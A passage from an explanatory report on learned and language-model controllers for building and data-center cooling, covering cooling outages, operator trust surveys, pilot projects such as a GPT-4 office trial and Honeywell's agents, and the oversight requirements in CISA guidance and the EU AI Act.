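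Hughes argued that people should not have had to intervene, because restarting chillers is a job for software. The data center consultant John Booth instead blamed a basic design flaw, arguing that the dip should have triggered backup generators to keep the cooling running and that the company should have tested the whole system against such events. Both views are plausible, since better software would have shortened the shutdown, even though only a better power system would have prevented it. The written procedure also contributed to the delay, because it was slow to carry out when so many chillers were down, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*.

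A learned controller that sets water temperatures could do little in such an emergency, but its earlier choices would affect how long staff had to respond. In a hypothetical example, the chillers cannot start when the water is above 75 °F, and the water warms by 1 °F a minute after they stop. Staff would have 30 minutes to restart them if the water was at 45 °F when they stopped, but 25 if the controller had raised it to 50 °F to save energy. Energy-saving controllers often do choose warmer water, and the usual limits on supply temperature do not account for restart time. A designer could account for it by working out how long a manual restart takes and capping the water temperature to leave staff at least that long.

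### A manual mistake that stopped trading, 2025

People and a lack of automation caused the cooling failure at CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois, in November 2025. The site hosts the markets of CME Group, a derivatives exchange that handles trillions of dollars in trades each day, and the failure stopped trading for more than ten hours.

On the day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode without following the proper procedure, according to a confidential report on the outage described by Carrier Management (2025). CyrusOne said the mistake involved draining the towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system was overloaded, and temperatures rose. The first attempts to fix the problem made it worse, and several chillers then failed.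 CyrusOne brought in engineers, executives and extra cooling equipment to recover.

Unlike the staff in Sydney, the people at Aurora had hours to act. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that technical problems began about 12 hours before the outage took down the markets, and that CyrusOne first told its clients at 4:19 a.m. on Thanksgiving. CME could have moved trading to a backup site near New York, but decided against this complicated step because the available information suggested a short outage. The choice was understandable, but it made the recovery depend on a forecast by people who were still struggling to diagnose the fault. A rule agreed in advance, such as moving trading if cooling has not returned within two hours, would have depended less on that forecast.

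CyrusOne has since updated its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and increased training, and it is strengthening the equipment in stages.

Industry executives blamed the outage partly on the lack of basic automatic temperature controls and automation that could override human mistakes. Aurora is the strongest case of the four for more automation, but it is a weaker case for a learned controller, because a fixed rule that blocked the mode change until staff had completed each step might have prevented the outage.

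Seasonal mode changes are also difficult for programs that learn from data. If the towers change to winter mode once a year, five years of records contain only five examples. Changing the mode can alter what a command does, as Luo and colleagues found with free cooling. Without information about the towers' mode, a learned controller could therefore have kept planning for cooling they could no longer provide. The program at the Berkeley office made a similar error after staff closed the dampers during the wildfire.

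### How often cooling is the cause

Cooling causes far fewer data center outages than power does. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 85 operators named the primary cause of their most recent impactful outage. Power accounted for 56 percent, and cooling appears to have come second at 13 percent, or about 11 outages. With so few cases, cooling's true share could be anywhere from 7 to 22 percent, even if the operators who answered were typical of the industry.

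The categories also hide how failures combine. Prineville, Tokyo and Aurora fit under "cooling", but the Sydney outage began with a power disturbance, continued because software did not restart the chillers, and worsened because of the order in which people restarted them. Donnellan and colleagues warn that outages often have several related causes and that the root cause can be hard to isolate.

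In the same survey, 89 percent of operators who had an impactful outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, up from 80 percent in 2024. This figure covers all outages, including those caused by power problems, and it is easier to see how to prevent an outage after it has happened. Still, the figure is consistent with the four cases. Facebook corrected a faulty sequence, Microsoft changed its restart order and CyrusOne revised its cold-weather procedures. AWS could have discovered by testing that its fail-safe did not work.

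Donnellan and colleagues report that in Uptime's separate survey on resiliency, 92 percent of respondents thought human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. When asked how, 59 percent said staff had failed to follow procedures, the most common answer.

Outage surveys, like the field studies, leave out the failures that people prevented, so these numbers are not enough to conclude that software should replace the staff. The surveys also count a badly written procedure as human error, and a badly chosen limit in a learned controller would be much the same kind of mistake. Automation can remove errors made during routine work but leave those made when someone designs or configures the system.

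### When the controls lock people out

In Sydney, a protective lockout on the chillers prevented staff from restarting them. The lockout was reasonable because it depended on the water temperature, which the chillers could measure directly, and it ended when the water cooled. Staff could also regain control by turning off the servers. Without the lockout, they might have destroyed the chillers and lengthened the outage.

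A lockout is harder to justify in a home. Some electric utilities pay households for permission to raise their thermostat setpoints on hot afternoons, when air conditioning strains the grid. If the program also blocks the household from lowering the setpoint, the utility has more control over the temperature than the people in the home. The question of who should have that control arises whether or not the software learns from data.

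The argument for a lockout is that the utility needs a reliable reduction in demand. Suppose 10,000 homes each cut their demand by 1 kW, for a total of 10 MW. If 30 percent override the change, the reduction falls to 7 MW, and in a severe shortage the utility might have to cut off power to whole neighborhoods. Every home there would lose its air conditioning, including homes that never joined the program.

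But the utility can often get the same reduction without locking anyone out. If it expects 30 percent of homes to override, it can enroll about 14,300 homes instead of 10,000 and still get 10 MW. It would need a larger margin on the hottest days, when more people are likely to override at once. This costs more, but it leaves the decision with the people who know whether there is a baby or a sick person in the room.

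If a utility reserves the right to block overrides, it should do so only in a declared grid emergency, for a fixed period, and with households' advance agreement to those terms. Consent from the person who pays the bill is not enough for everyone else in the home, so the lockout should also end automatically if the room gets too hot, whatever the setpoint. Anyone at home should also be able to end the lockout at the thermostat, since a phone line could be overwhelmed if thousands of households called on the same afternoon.

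## What operators say they would let AI control

Data center operators have more say than households over who controls their cooling. Since 2022, Uptime Institute has asked them each year what they would trust AI to do. In the 2026 survey, 613 owners and operators chose from a list the tasks in which they would let AI make operational decisions if it were adequately trained on past data. Donnellan and colleagues compare their answers with those of 630 people who answered the same question in 2025.

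| Task | 2025 | 2026 | Who usually acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% | Staff |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% | Staff |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% | Staff, after a manager's review |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% | The software |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% | Managers and staff |
| Configuration changes | 14% | 16% | The software |
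| None of these | 6% | 9% | |

Most of the changes since 2025 could be due to chance. If both groups were random samples, the fall in support for equipment control would be smaller than its margin of error of about 5 points. The rise in respondents who would allow no AI is borderline. The ranking of tasks is more reliable, since in both years more than twice as many respondents would let AI analyze alarms as would let it control equipment.

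### Why some tasks get more trust

Operators most trust uses of AI in which a person decides whether to act on its output. If a program wrongly predicts that a pump is about to fail, a technician loses an hour inspecting a healthy pump. When software controls the equipment, staff learn of a mistake from the readings after the software has acted. But advice can also do harm. A program that puts a coolant leak at the bottom of a list of 200 alarms may delay the response as much as a bad command would.

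It also matters how easily staff can undo a mistake. They can lower a chilled-water setpoint from 48 °F back to 44 with one command, and the water will cool again if the chillers are running. Reversing a configuration change, such as a change to which machines work together or what mode they run in, can take hours of manual work. The switch to cold-weather mode at Aurora was a change of this kind, although people, not AI, made it.

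Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, takes "configuration changes" to mean fully automatic configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, and found no product that does this. The 16 percent who would allow it may have approved something that nobody sells. Several companies do sell equipment control, including etalytics, whose software runs the cooling in Bonn.

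Preset ranges make equipment control safer because an engineer can rule out the worst settings in advance. Donnellan and colleagues describe the 31 percent as willing to let AI choose setpoints "within pre-defined ranges", but the option on their chart gives system setpoints as an example of equipment control and doesn't mention ranges. Some respondents may have assumed the software would have no limits and refused control they would have accepted within a range such as 42 to 48 °F.

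Physical risk doesn't fully explain which tasks operators would let AI control. Only 24 percent of respondents would let it arrange shifts, although a manager can check a schedule in minutes and correct it. They may object to software managing people, or doubt that it would know who can cover for whom.

### The older yes-or-no question

From 2022 to 2024, Uptime asked whether respondents would trust adequately trained AI to make operational decisions in a data center. Uptime Institute (2024) reports that 76 percent said yes in 2022, 64 percent in 2023 and 58 percent in 2024, with 502 to 557 answers a year. The first drop is much too large to be chance, and the second is just large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. Uptime called this the third yearly decline, but three years of figures cover only two year-to-year changes.

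A trend line from 76 percent in 2022 to 31 percent for equipment control in 2026 would be misleading, because Uptime Institute (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with the list of tasks. Under the old wording, an operator who trusted AI to rank alarms but not to move a valve had to give one answer for both. The new wording lets that operator answer separately for each task.

About 58 percent of respondents said yes in 2024. In 2025, about 94 percent would allow at least one use, but only 35 percent would allow equipment control. Trust therefore appears to have risen by 36 points or fallen by 23, depending on which 2025 figure is compared with the earlier "yes". Either change could appear even if nobody had changed their mind.

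### An AI that few respondents have used

Uptime asked respondents to assume the AI was adequately trained, which removed one of their best reasons to doubt it. The early networks in the Google and Trane trials, for instance, learned too little because their training records were repetitive. An operator can reasonably support a well-trained controller in a survey and still refuse the one a vendor is offering.

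The survey also left "AI" undefined, and few organizations have experience with AI built for data centers. Talib (2025) writes in *AI in data* that many operators equate software that tunes chillers with chatbots that make things up. In FOSS Force's *Will Generative AI Be the Robot Running the Data Center?* (2024), Uptime's chief technology officer, Chris Brown, also linked the falling trust to generative AI, which he said sometimes gets things "spectacularly wrong". But he added that most people in the industry are uncomfortable with independent control itself and worry more as the decision to use it gets closer.

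Talib argues that a chiller control loop is at no risk of hallucination, which is when a generative model confidently states something false. This is true in a narrow sense, but a learned controller can also be confidently wrong, for example when all its networks have learned from the same faulty sensor. Smolaks lists six common objections to AI in data centers, and only hallucination is specific to generative models. Loss of control, hidden reasoning and unclear accountability are reasonable concerns about a chiller controller too.

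Uptime Institute reads more into the answers than they can support. In 2025, it concluded that most respondents see software that controls equipment as an unacceptable risk. But it had asked what people would let AI control, and someone might leave the box for equipment empty because their site is too small to benefit. In 2024, it suggested that operators trust AI less as they learn more about it. To test that, it would need to compare people who have used a learned controller with people who have not.

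Answers about data quality are another reason for caution. In the 2026 survey, 93 percent of respondents were very or mostly confident that their operational data was accurate, but Donnellan and colleagues write that many operators privately admit they do not trust their data. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), about three in four vendors said at least some of their customers hesitate to use AI because they worry about data quality. The concern is sensible, given how many faulty sensors and mismatched units turned up in the field trials.

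### Fewer people expect fewer mistakes

The clearest change in 2026 was in the answers to a separate question about the benefits of AI. The share of respondents who named a lower risk of human error fell from 51 to 40 percent, a drop of about twice the margin of error. The share who named higher efficiency also fell, from 58 to 52 percent, while the share who named higher staff productivity rose slightly. Donnellan and colleagues think repeated reports of AI mistakes in ordinary business software made operators more cautious.

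AI control may also lead to new human errors. Weinschenk (2026), in *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, warns that staff get worse at tasks they perform less often. An operator who relies on software to diagnose faults may lose the habit of working out how a pump, a valve and a temperature alarm are connected. New employees may never learn to do this if a company trains them quickly in a few tasks and leaves the hard problems to a handful of experts.

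Weinschenk acknowledges that little research directly examines skill decay in data centers, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. One medical study found that doctors who had used AI for three months became significantly worse at detecting abnormalities without it. In an Australian aviation study, pilots who trusted AI more were slower to override it, even when a collision was possible. These findings are reasons for concern, but neither shows how quickly a chiller operator's skills fade. With or without AI, a plant operator may face a serious cooling fault only once in several years, while a doctor may look for abnormalities every day.

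The most direct evidence is anecdotal. Data center managers told Uptime about staff who concentrated so hard on scanning QR codes during inspections that they missed visible leaks and swollen, smelly batteries. QR codes involve no AI, and the staff had not necessarily lost any skill. But people watching a learned controller's screen could miss problems in the same way, especially faults that barely change the sensor readings.

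### When an override needs skilled staff

An override usually returns a plant to its old automatic rules, so staff only have to notice that something is wrong and flip a switch. They need much more skill if the old rules fail too, or if the machines have stopped and won't restart by themselves, as happened with the chillers in Sydney.

Suppose a data hall will overheat 20 minutes after its chillers stop. A practiced crew takes 5 minutes to find the cause and 10 to restart the chillers, so it finishes with 5 minutes to spare. A crew that is out of practice and takes twice as long needs 30 minutes, so the servers shut down even if the override switch works.

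Staff get few chances to practice taking over from a reliable controller. If it hands back control twice a year at a site with five crews, each crew handles, on average, one handover every two and a half years. A drill every three months would give each crew ten times as much practice. Weinschenk recommends manual drills for staff at every level of experience, and wants junior employees to help write the operating procedures so that they learn how the systems fit together.

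Learned control may take away less of operators' manual practice than the word "autonomous" suggests, because the old sequence of operations already chose most setpoints and staff were not running the plant by hand every day. But operators can lose their sense of what normal operation looks like. If a controller keeps changing the water temperature for good reasons, they can no longer infer much from an odd temperature.

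The problem is harder at a site with no permanent staff. Uptime Institute (2025) describes cooling systems as leading a shift toward such "dark" facilities. In the example above, a 30-minute drive to the site would use up all the available time. An unstaffed site therefore needs a fallback that restores cooling without people, or a way to move its computing work elsewhere quickly.

### Why projects stall

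Learned control has spread slowly in office buildings, even though researchers have studied it for decades. In *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) report on a 2023 workshop of researchers, companies and government staff. As far as they know, Siemens ended its work on model predictive control (MPC) for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019. Henze and colleagues mainly blame the lack of a clear business case, since few field studies report their costs.

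Some of the cost comes from getting permission to change anything. QCoefficient, a company that optimizes temperature setpoints in large buildings, needs access to each building's management system. Its co-founder, Vince Cushing, said granting access might cost the system's supplier about $10,000 in labor, but QCoefficient typically pays about $60,000. The costs continue after installation. In two projects covering 108 homes in Georgia and Alabama, engineers had to repair connections because equipment makers sometimes changed their data formats at short notice.

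Workshop participants said that a few complaints from occupants or one frustrated operator can end a project, however large the savings. Cushing added that earlier vendors had promised to "optimize" buildings and failed, which "poisoned the well" for later ones. Given that experience, operators have good reason to ask a new vendor why its product will be different.

Decision-makers also see the savings as fragile. Unlike insulation, a learned controller can stop working when the internet connection fails, and it saves nothing while it is switched off. Being easy to switch off is partly a safety advantage, because people will keep the product on only if it stays useful. A vendor that made it harder to switch off to protect the savings would remove a safeguard.

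The workshop is better evidence about sellers and researchers than about operators. The list of speakers and participants includes no one who ran a building for a living, so the workshop's account of operators' frustrations is second-hand. People who sell a technology may also prefer to blame slow sales on distrust rather than on a weak product. But Henze and colleagues, who have a combined 90 years in the field, largely blame their own research community.

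Data center operators have a similar reason to doubt the advertised savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what an operator can achieve at another site. Ten years after Google reported its 40 percent reduction, the industry still cites that figure as a benchmark.

### What staff did with the controllers they had

Few interviews exist with staff who have used a learned controller, but several projects recorded what staff chose to do with one. Many kept some functions and refused others. In the federal trial of Nantum, for example, the data displays were far more popular than the automatic control.

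Another evaluation for the federal government had a similar result. The General Services Administration (GSA) tested supervisory software in a building with courtrooms, after a 17-week installation. The operations team liked how the software timed the morning warm-up, and the managers preferred its graphs to those of their existing system. The graphs also helped them find pumps that were running too much. But feedback on comfort was mostly negative, and the operations team eventually asked to have the software disabled. It is unclear whether this software learned from data, but staff did use their authority over a supervisory controller because of comfort, as the courthouse staff in St. Louis did because of equipment wear.

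At some of QCoefficient's buildings, staff let software choose the setpoints, but only in one plan a day, which an operator checks before sending it to the BMS. This makes security easier to manage, particularly in federal buildings behind a government firewall, and Cushing says it helps build trust. A person can realistically review one plan a day, but not the 288 decisions a day that Google's controller makes. However, a morning plan can't respond to an afternoon heat wave or a failed chiller unless someone steps in.

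After the first MPC tests at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, engineers there wrote rules that imitate what MPC had done by adjusting the supply air temperature according to the outdoor temperature. The rules achieved much of the energy saving with far less complexity, according to Henze and colleagues. Staff can read such rules, predict what they will do and fix them without a specialist. When a simple rule provides most of the benefit, a learned controller may be most useful for discovering that rule.

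Some managers and occupants also kept their spaces out of experiments at the University of Michigan and North Carolina State University. The researchers changed temperature setpoints in 18 buildings to study the trade-off between shifting electricity use quickly and using energy efficiently. They found that how easily they could connect to a building depended more on its operators than on the brand of its control system.

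### Permission and actual use

In 2023, 64 percent of respondents told Uptime Institute that they would trust AI to make operational decisions. Most AI in data center management that year only gave advice, according to Uptime's *Operators’ trust in AI drops* (2023). Smolaks, O'Brien and Bizo (2024), in *The impact of AI on data center operations (Part I)*, also found that keeping a person in the loop was the most common approach. For example, Coolgradient, a product running in 18 data centers owned by Digital Realty, recommends fan speeds and valve settings, and staff make the changes.

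More people said they would trust AI decisions than used AI to make them. This does not prove that they were insincere, because an operator can trust the technology and still have good reason to spend the money on sealing air leaks instead. Smolaks and colleagues advise that advanced autonomous tools mainly suit modern sites that have already tried cheaper improvements, such as those with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.3. In the 2026 survey, only 23 percent of respondents worked at a site that efficient.

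Trust can also grow with use. Google's operators asked for DeepMind's system to control the plant directly after they had carried out its recommendations themselves. They had seen the advice work in their own plant, which is much better evidence than a vendor's claim or a news story about chatbots. But they also worked for the company building the system. The federal staff who tried Nantum and the courtroom software became less willing to give up control, or at least no more willing.

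Vendors cite their own safety records as a reason for trust. Vigilent, which has used machine learning to control cooling since 2008, told Smolaks that its product has never caused an outage because it returns to full cooling if the AI has a problem. A long record without outages would be valuable evidence if the company also published the number of sites, the hours under AI control and how often the system returned to full cooling. The Tokyo outage involved a similar fallback, which failed when the controls went offline.

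Uptime could learn more by asking operators what their software did last month. In a survey about permission, a site that allows direct control counts as trusting AI even if staff leave the controller off half the time. The hours in automatic mode, the number of overrides and the reasons for them would give a more accurate picture. Many control systems already log the hours and overrides, and staff could record the reasons in a sentence.

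## Language-model agents in facility operation and official guidance

Some of the operators who told Uptime they distrust AI may have been thinking of chatbots, and companies have begun connecting the models behind chatbots, called large language models (LLMs), to buildings. An LLM is trained on vast amounts of text to reply to the text it receives. It becomes an agent when other software lets it use tools, such as a database search or a command to the BMS. The agent receives a goal, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next.

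The learned controllers in the earlier trials had a much narrower job than a language-model agent does. BCOOLER chose at most 12 settings, and its program could check every candidate against the limits. An agent can also read a work order, a manual or a complaint. If a tenant writes that room 412 is freezing, the agent might look up which unit heats the room, find a note about a stuck damper and order a repair.

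*Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) describes a prototype that answers questions about energy use and manages connected appliances. Dong (2026) proposes a larger system with 11 specialist agents and 72 tools. With that many tools, there are about 1.9 billion possible plans of five tool calls (72⁵), not counting the different temperatures and times the agents could choose. Software can check each call as it arrives but can't test every plan in advance, and a call that is harmless by itself may be harmful after the four before it.

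### GPT-4 in a Yokohama office

In early 2024, a team from Mitsubishi Electric and the Matsuo Institute had GPT-4, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced, choose the heating settings in a working office in Yokohama, Japan. Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Office-in-the-Loop*, report that the office had seven heating and cooling units and about 19 people on an average day. The test ran for four weeks in January and February and for two more in February and March. Every two hours during the working day, the system went through these steps:

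1. Software collected the temperature near each unit, an estimate of the unit's power use, the outdoor conditions and the occupants' comfort ratings, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot).
2. It wrote these into a prompt, together with the results of earlier settings.
3. GPT-4 answered the prompt ten times, and the most frequent answer for each unit became the new setting.
4. Human operators checked the settings, and people entered them by hand.

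On days when GPT-4 chose the settings, the office used 48 percent less electricity than under the ordinary controls, and comfort ratings were 26 percent closer to neutral. The weather does not seem to explain the saving, because adjusting for outdoor temperature and occupancy raised the estimated reduction from about 40 kWh a day to 49.5 kWh.

But the baseline was easy to beat, as it was in the Indiana house. The ordinary controls held all seven units at 23 °C, while GPT-4 often chose 19 or 20 °C or switched units off. A person who did the same might have saved much of the energy. The baseline also covers at most about eight of the 30 working days, since energy use averaged about 82 kWh a day under the ordinary controls, 43 kWh under GPT-4 and 54 kWh over the whole test.

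A second version of the system also gave the model a description of a map showing where people were sitting. It saved less, 35 percent, with nearly the same gain in comfort. *ThermoLLM* (2026) interprets this as a sign that redundant information can make a model's decisions worse. But the map was not redundant, since Sawada and colleagues found that without it, the model could switch off the heating in an occupied area because nobody there had sent a rating. Some of the first version's extra saving may therefore have come from treating areas without ratings as empty.

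The safeguards were also weaker than they appear. The allowed range of 18 to 26 °C was an instruction in the prompt, which the model could fail to follow. The real limit was the operators' check, which was practical because the model made only a few decisions a day. The test can't show how the system would behave without that check.

Sawada and colleagues took ten answers each time because single answers varied. In a preliminary exercise, they asked GPT-4 how far to open the cooling valves in four imaginary rooms with a target of 22 °C. It gave more cooling to a room at 19 °C than to one at 23 °C, and only about 30 percent of its answers ranked the rooms consistently. Several newer models still varied by about 2 °C from run to run on the office data. Asking for a reason with each setting made the answers steadier. When asked for a reason, Google's Gemini 2.0 gave a single answer within 0.5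 °C of the average of ten ordinary answers more than 90 percent of the time. This measures how closely the answers agreed, and answers that agree can still be wrong.

The reasons a model gives are weak evidence of how it reached its decision. Three newer models chose the same temperatures, but when the team asked them to justify their settings with an equation, they wrote different equations. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in fault diagnosis, where a model named air-handler faults with almost perfect accuracy but could give the wrong cause. An operator who relied on its explanation might repair the wrong part.

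### Little evidence beyond one office

Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Fifteen concerned control, and 12 of those used only simulations. The Yokohama office was the only real building in which a language model had chosen settings, and none of the 66 studies reported sustained use. The reviewers judged that no application was ready for industry now and that three, including the Yokohama system, were suitable in the near term. They say the Yokohama test lasted about seven and a half weeks, but that includes a gap of more than two weeks between the two test periods.

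Sawada and colleagues think language models are better suited to tasks that delay ordinary control projects, such as matching cryptic sensor names to equipment and finding instructions in manuals. This is a sensible place to start, since a person can check the result before it affects any equipment. For control, they still prefer MPC, RL and fixed rules. In one simulation they cite, ChatGPT cut energy use by 16.8 percent and RL cut it by 24.1 percent, which supports that preference, at least for older language models.

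Speed is another reason. Agents take seconds to minutes to respond, which is fast enough for a setpoint that changes every two hours but too slow for a damper that must react within seconds. Two simulated systems avoid the delay or the unpredictability by giving the language model a different role. In *DCoPilot* (2026), a language model helps generate a cooling policy, which engineers could test before using. The policy then picks air temperatures and fan airflow every 15 minutes. *LC-Opt* trains a language model to imitate an RL controller and explain its actions in words, but the model may copy those actions without learning the reasons for them. *LC-Opt* also converts RL policies into decision trees, which staff could read and check line by line.

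### Honeywell's pilot at NVIDIA

Honeywell Technologies, a maker of building controls, launched an agent product called Forge Cognition in October 2026. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports that customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode and override it at any time. But the autonomous mode is not yet available. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, quotes the company's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu: "We have not opened up an autonomy right now." He expects people to stay in the loop for probably two to three years.

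The main pilot is at Voyager, NVIDIA's headquarters building in Santa Clara, California, where the software covers about 900 pieces of equipment. The agents sort alarms and analyze energy use by themselves, but staff decide whether to change anything. Venkatarayalu said 90 to 95 percent of the alarms in the building's security system had been false, and eight or nine people on each shift had to clear them. Honeywell reports up to 90 percent fewer unnecessary alerts from the building management system.

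That figure doesn't count the real alarms that the agent wrongly dismisses, which is the mistake that matters most for safety. Suppose a building produces 1,000 alarms a day, 920 of them false. Removing 90 percent of the false alarms would leave staff with about 170 to read. But if the agent also dismissed 5 percent of the 80 real alarms, it would hide four real problems a day. Honeywell could measure this error, because operators can open any alarm and mark whether they agree with the agent. But busy staff will seldom open alarms the agent has marked as harmless, so someone would have to review a random sample of them.

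The agents also detected that the heating in some zones did not respond when the outdoor temperature rose above 58 °F. Honeywell estimates that changes such as fixing this fault could save close to 10 percent of the building's energy, but it has not yet achieved that saving. A fixed rule that turns the heating off in warm weather might be enough to fix it, much as simple rules captured a large part of MPC's savings in Berkeley.

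Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, makes a broader case for agents in Lichtenberg's *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex* (2026), arguing that people in hospitals, data centers and refineries can no longer keep up with the exceptions that automation leaves to them. The alarm count at Voyager supports him, although better alarm settings might also have reduced it.

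Venkatarayalu is more cautious about accuracy. In Lichtenberg's *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'* (2026), he says that customers demand 99.9999 percent, while the leading models "could be at 85%." A controller that makes 288 decisions a day would make about 43 mistakes daily at 85 percent accuracy and one every nine and a half years at 99.9999 percent. This comparison is only a rough guide, because accuracy depends heavily on the task and many wrong setpoints do no harm. Venkatarayalu also says he would not deploy the agents without his own control system in place, which is good safety advice, though his company sells that system.

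### NVIDIA's automatic response to leaks

NVIDIA's Mission Control, which helps run large data centers for AI, can act without approval, but it follows preset policies rather than a language model's decisions. Operators configure a response for each kind of coolant leak, based on its location and the number of devices affected (NVIDIA, 2026). Templates cover a single device, a rack, a row, a room and a whole building. When a sensor detects a leak, the software can stop computing jobs and isolate servers while the BMS manages the power circuits and cooling valves.

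A preset response suits this job because coolant can reach live electronics before a person has read the alarm. Engineers can also test it by triggering each sensor and watching what happens. The main risk is a false alarm. If one faulty sensor could trigger the response for a whole room, the software might cut off cooling to dozens of healthy racks. Counting the affected devices helps avoid this if the wider responses require alarms from several sensors.

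### Official advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published advice on using AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers machine learning, language models and agents. It asks owners of critical infrastructure to:

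- understand the risks of AI and train their staff
- check that they have a good reason to use it and can protect the data
- set up rules for governance and testing
- build in human oversight and fail-safes

The guidance sorts industrial computers into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. It places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on exported data. An agent with access only to exported data can give bad advice but can't open a valve. Forge Cognition's agents are instead designed to connect to the systems that heat, cool, secure and power a building.

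Learned cooling controllers do not fit neatly into the scheme either. CISA's examples for the supervisory levels are detecting faults, predicting maintenance and advising operators, whereas Google's software has chosen the setpoints for a whole plant since 2018. The general advice still applies to these controllers, particularly the warnings about poor sensor data, models that become less accurate as a plant changes, and staff who lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The agencies do not estimate how often these problems occur, so the guidance is better evidence of what experts worry about than of how systems fail.

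### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and most of its technical duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Software that runs cooling could be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product regulated by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. The second covers safety components used in operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* sets out.

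*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the infrastructure route a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once, including intended use as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a fire-alarm control system in a cloud computing center.

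Most learned cooling controllers are probably not high-risk by that description. A program that saves energy in an ordinary office or home does not run the listed infrastructure. A controller like Google's may serve critical digital infrastructure, but its purpose is to save energy, and separate interlocks protect the machines. However, the Act's definition of a safety component also includes one whose failure endangers people or property, so a cooling controller could arguably qualify. That argument would be stronger for a controller that could overheat a hall with no independent protection to stop it.

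A learned program that detects overheating in a critical data center and shuts down equipment falls more clearly under the high-risk rules. NVIDIA's leak policies have a similar purpose, but software that only follows rules people wrote is not AI under the Act. The strictest duties could therefore apply to neither the AI that runs a hall's cooling nor the conventional software that protects the hall.

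Agents are more likely to come under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules because they have many possible uses. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not expressly and consistently excluded them, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU guidelines clarify when AI systems are high-risk* (2026). A company that sells an agent able to operate safety equipment would have to exclude that use or meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

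Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Many cooling projects already had an override and a fallback. But if a language model's explanations are poor, the system could meet the requirement for a stop button while its overseers remain unsure when to use it. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and these reports might eventually supply some of the failure records that field studies lack.

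None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for critical infrastructure were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, extended the high-risk deadlines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

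### Which safeguards carry over to agents

Learned cooling controllers have had several advantages that come more from the plant and the task than from the learning method. A language-model agent will not necessarily have them.

| Property | Setpoint controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Listable actions | Software can check every candidate | Loses this, but narrow tools can restore it |
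| Measurable objective | Energy use and temperature | Keeps this for setpoints, loses it for broad tasks |
| Slow physics | Staff often have minutes or hours to correct a mistake | Keeps this for heating and cooling, loses it for door locks and circuit breakers |
| Independent local checks | The BMS can reject a command | Can be made to keep this if it cannot edit the checks |
| Working fallback | The old sequence takes over | Can be made to keep this if the old rules and staff remain |
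| Little access to other systems | It writes a few setpoints | Loses this unless designers restrict its permissions |

The old safeguards arguably transfer to language models, because most of them work regardless of what produced a command. A BMS with an upper limit of 48 °F will reject a command of 55 °F whether it comes from a language model or a neural network. A timer can detect that an agent has stopped responding, and the old control sequence can take over. Neubauer and colleagues' minimum safeguards for language models include fixed limits outside the model, a fallback that does not depend on it and a log of its outputs. Google and Trane had already used the first two with BCOOLER.

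A physics laboratory has applied the same idea to an agent that writes its own control programs. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), the agent designs experiments on trapped ions but never communicates with the equipment directly. A separate filter that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation must authorize each call. This shows that engineers can keep an independent check even when they can't list every action. But checking a program is harder than checking a temperature, because a program's effect can depend on the order of its steps and the state of the equipment.

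An agent could fix some weaknesses of earlier controllers. In Berkeley, an agent that read the operators' log might have learned that the dampers were closed because of the wildfire and asked the MPC program for a new plan.

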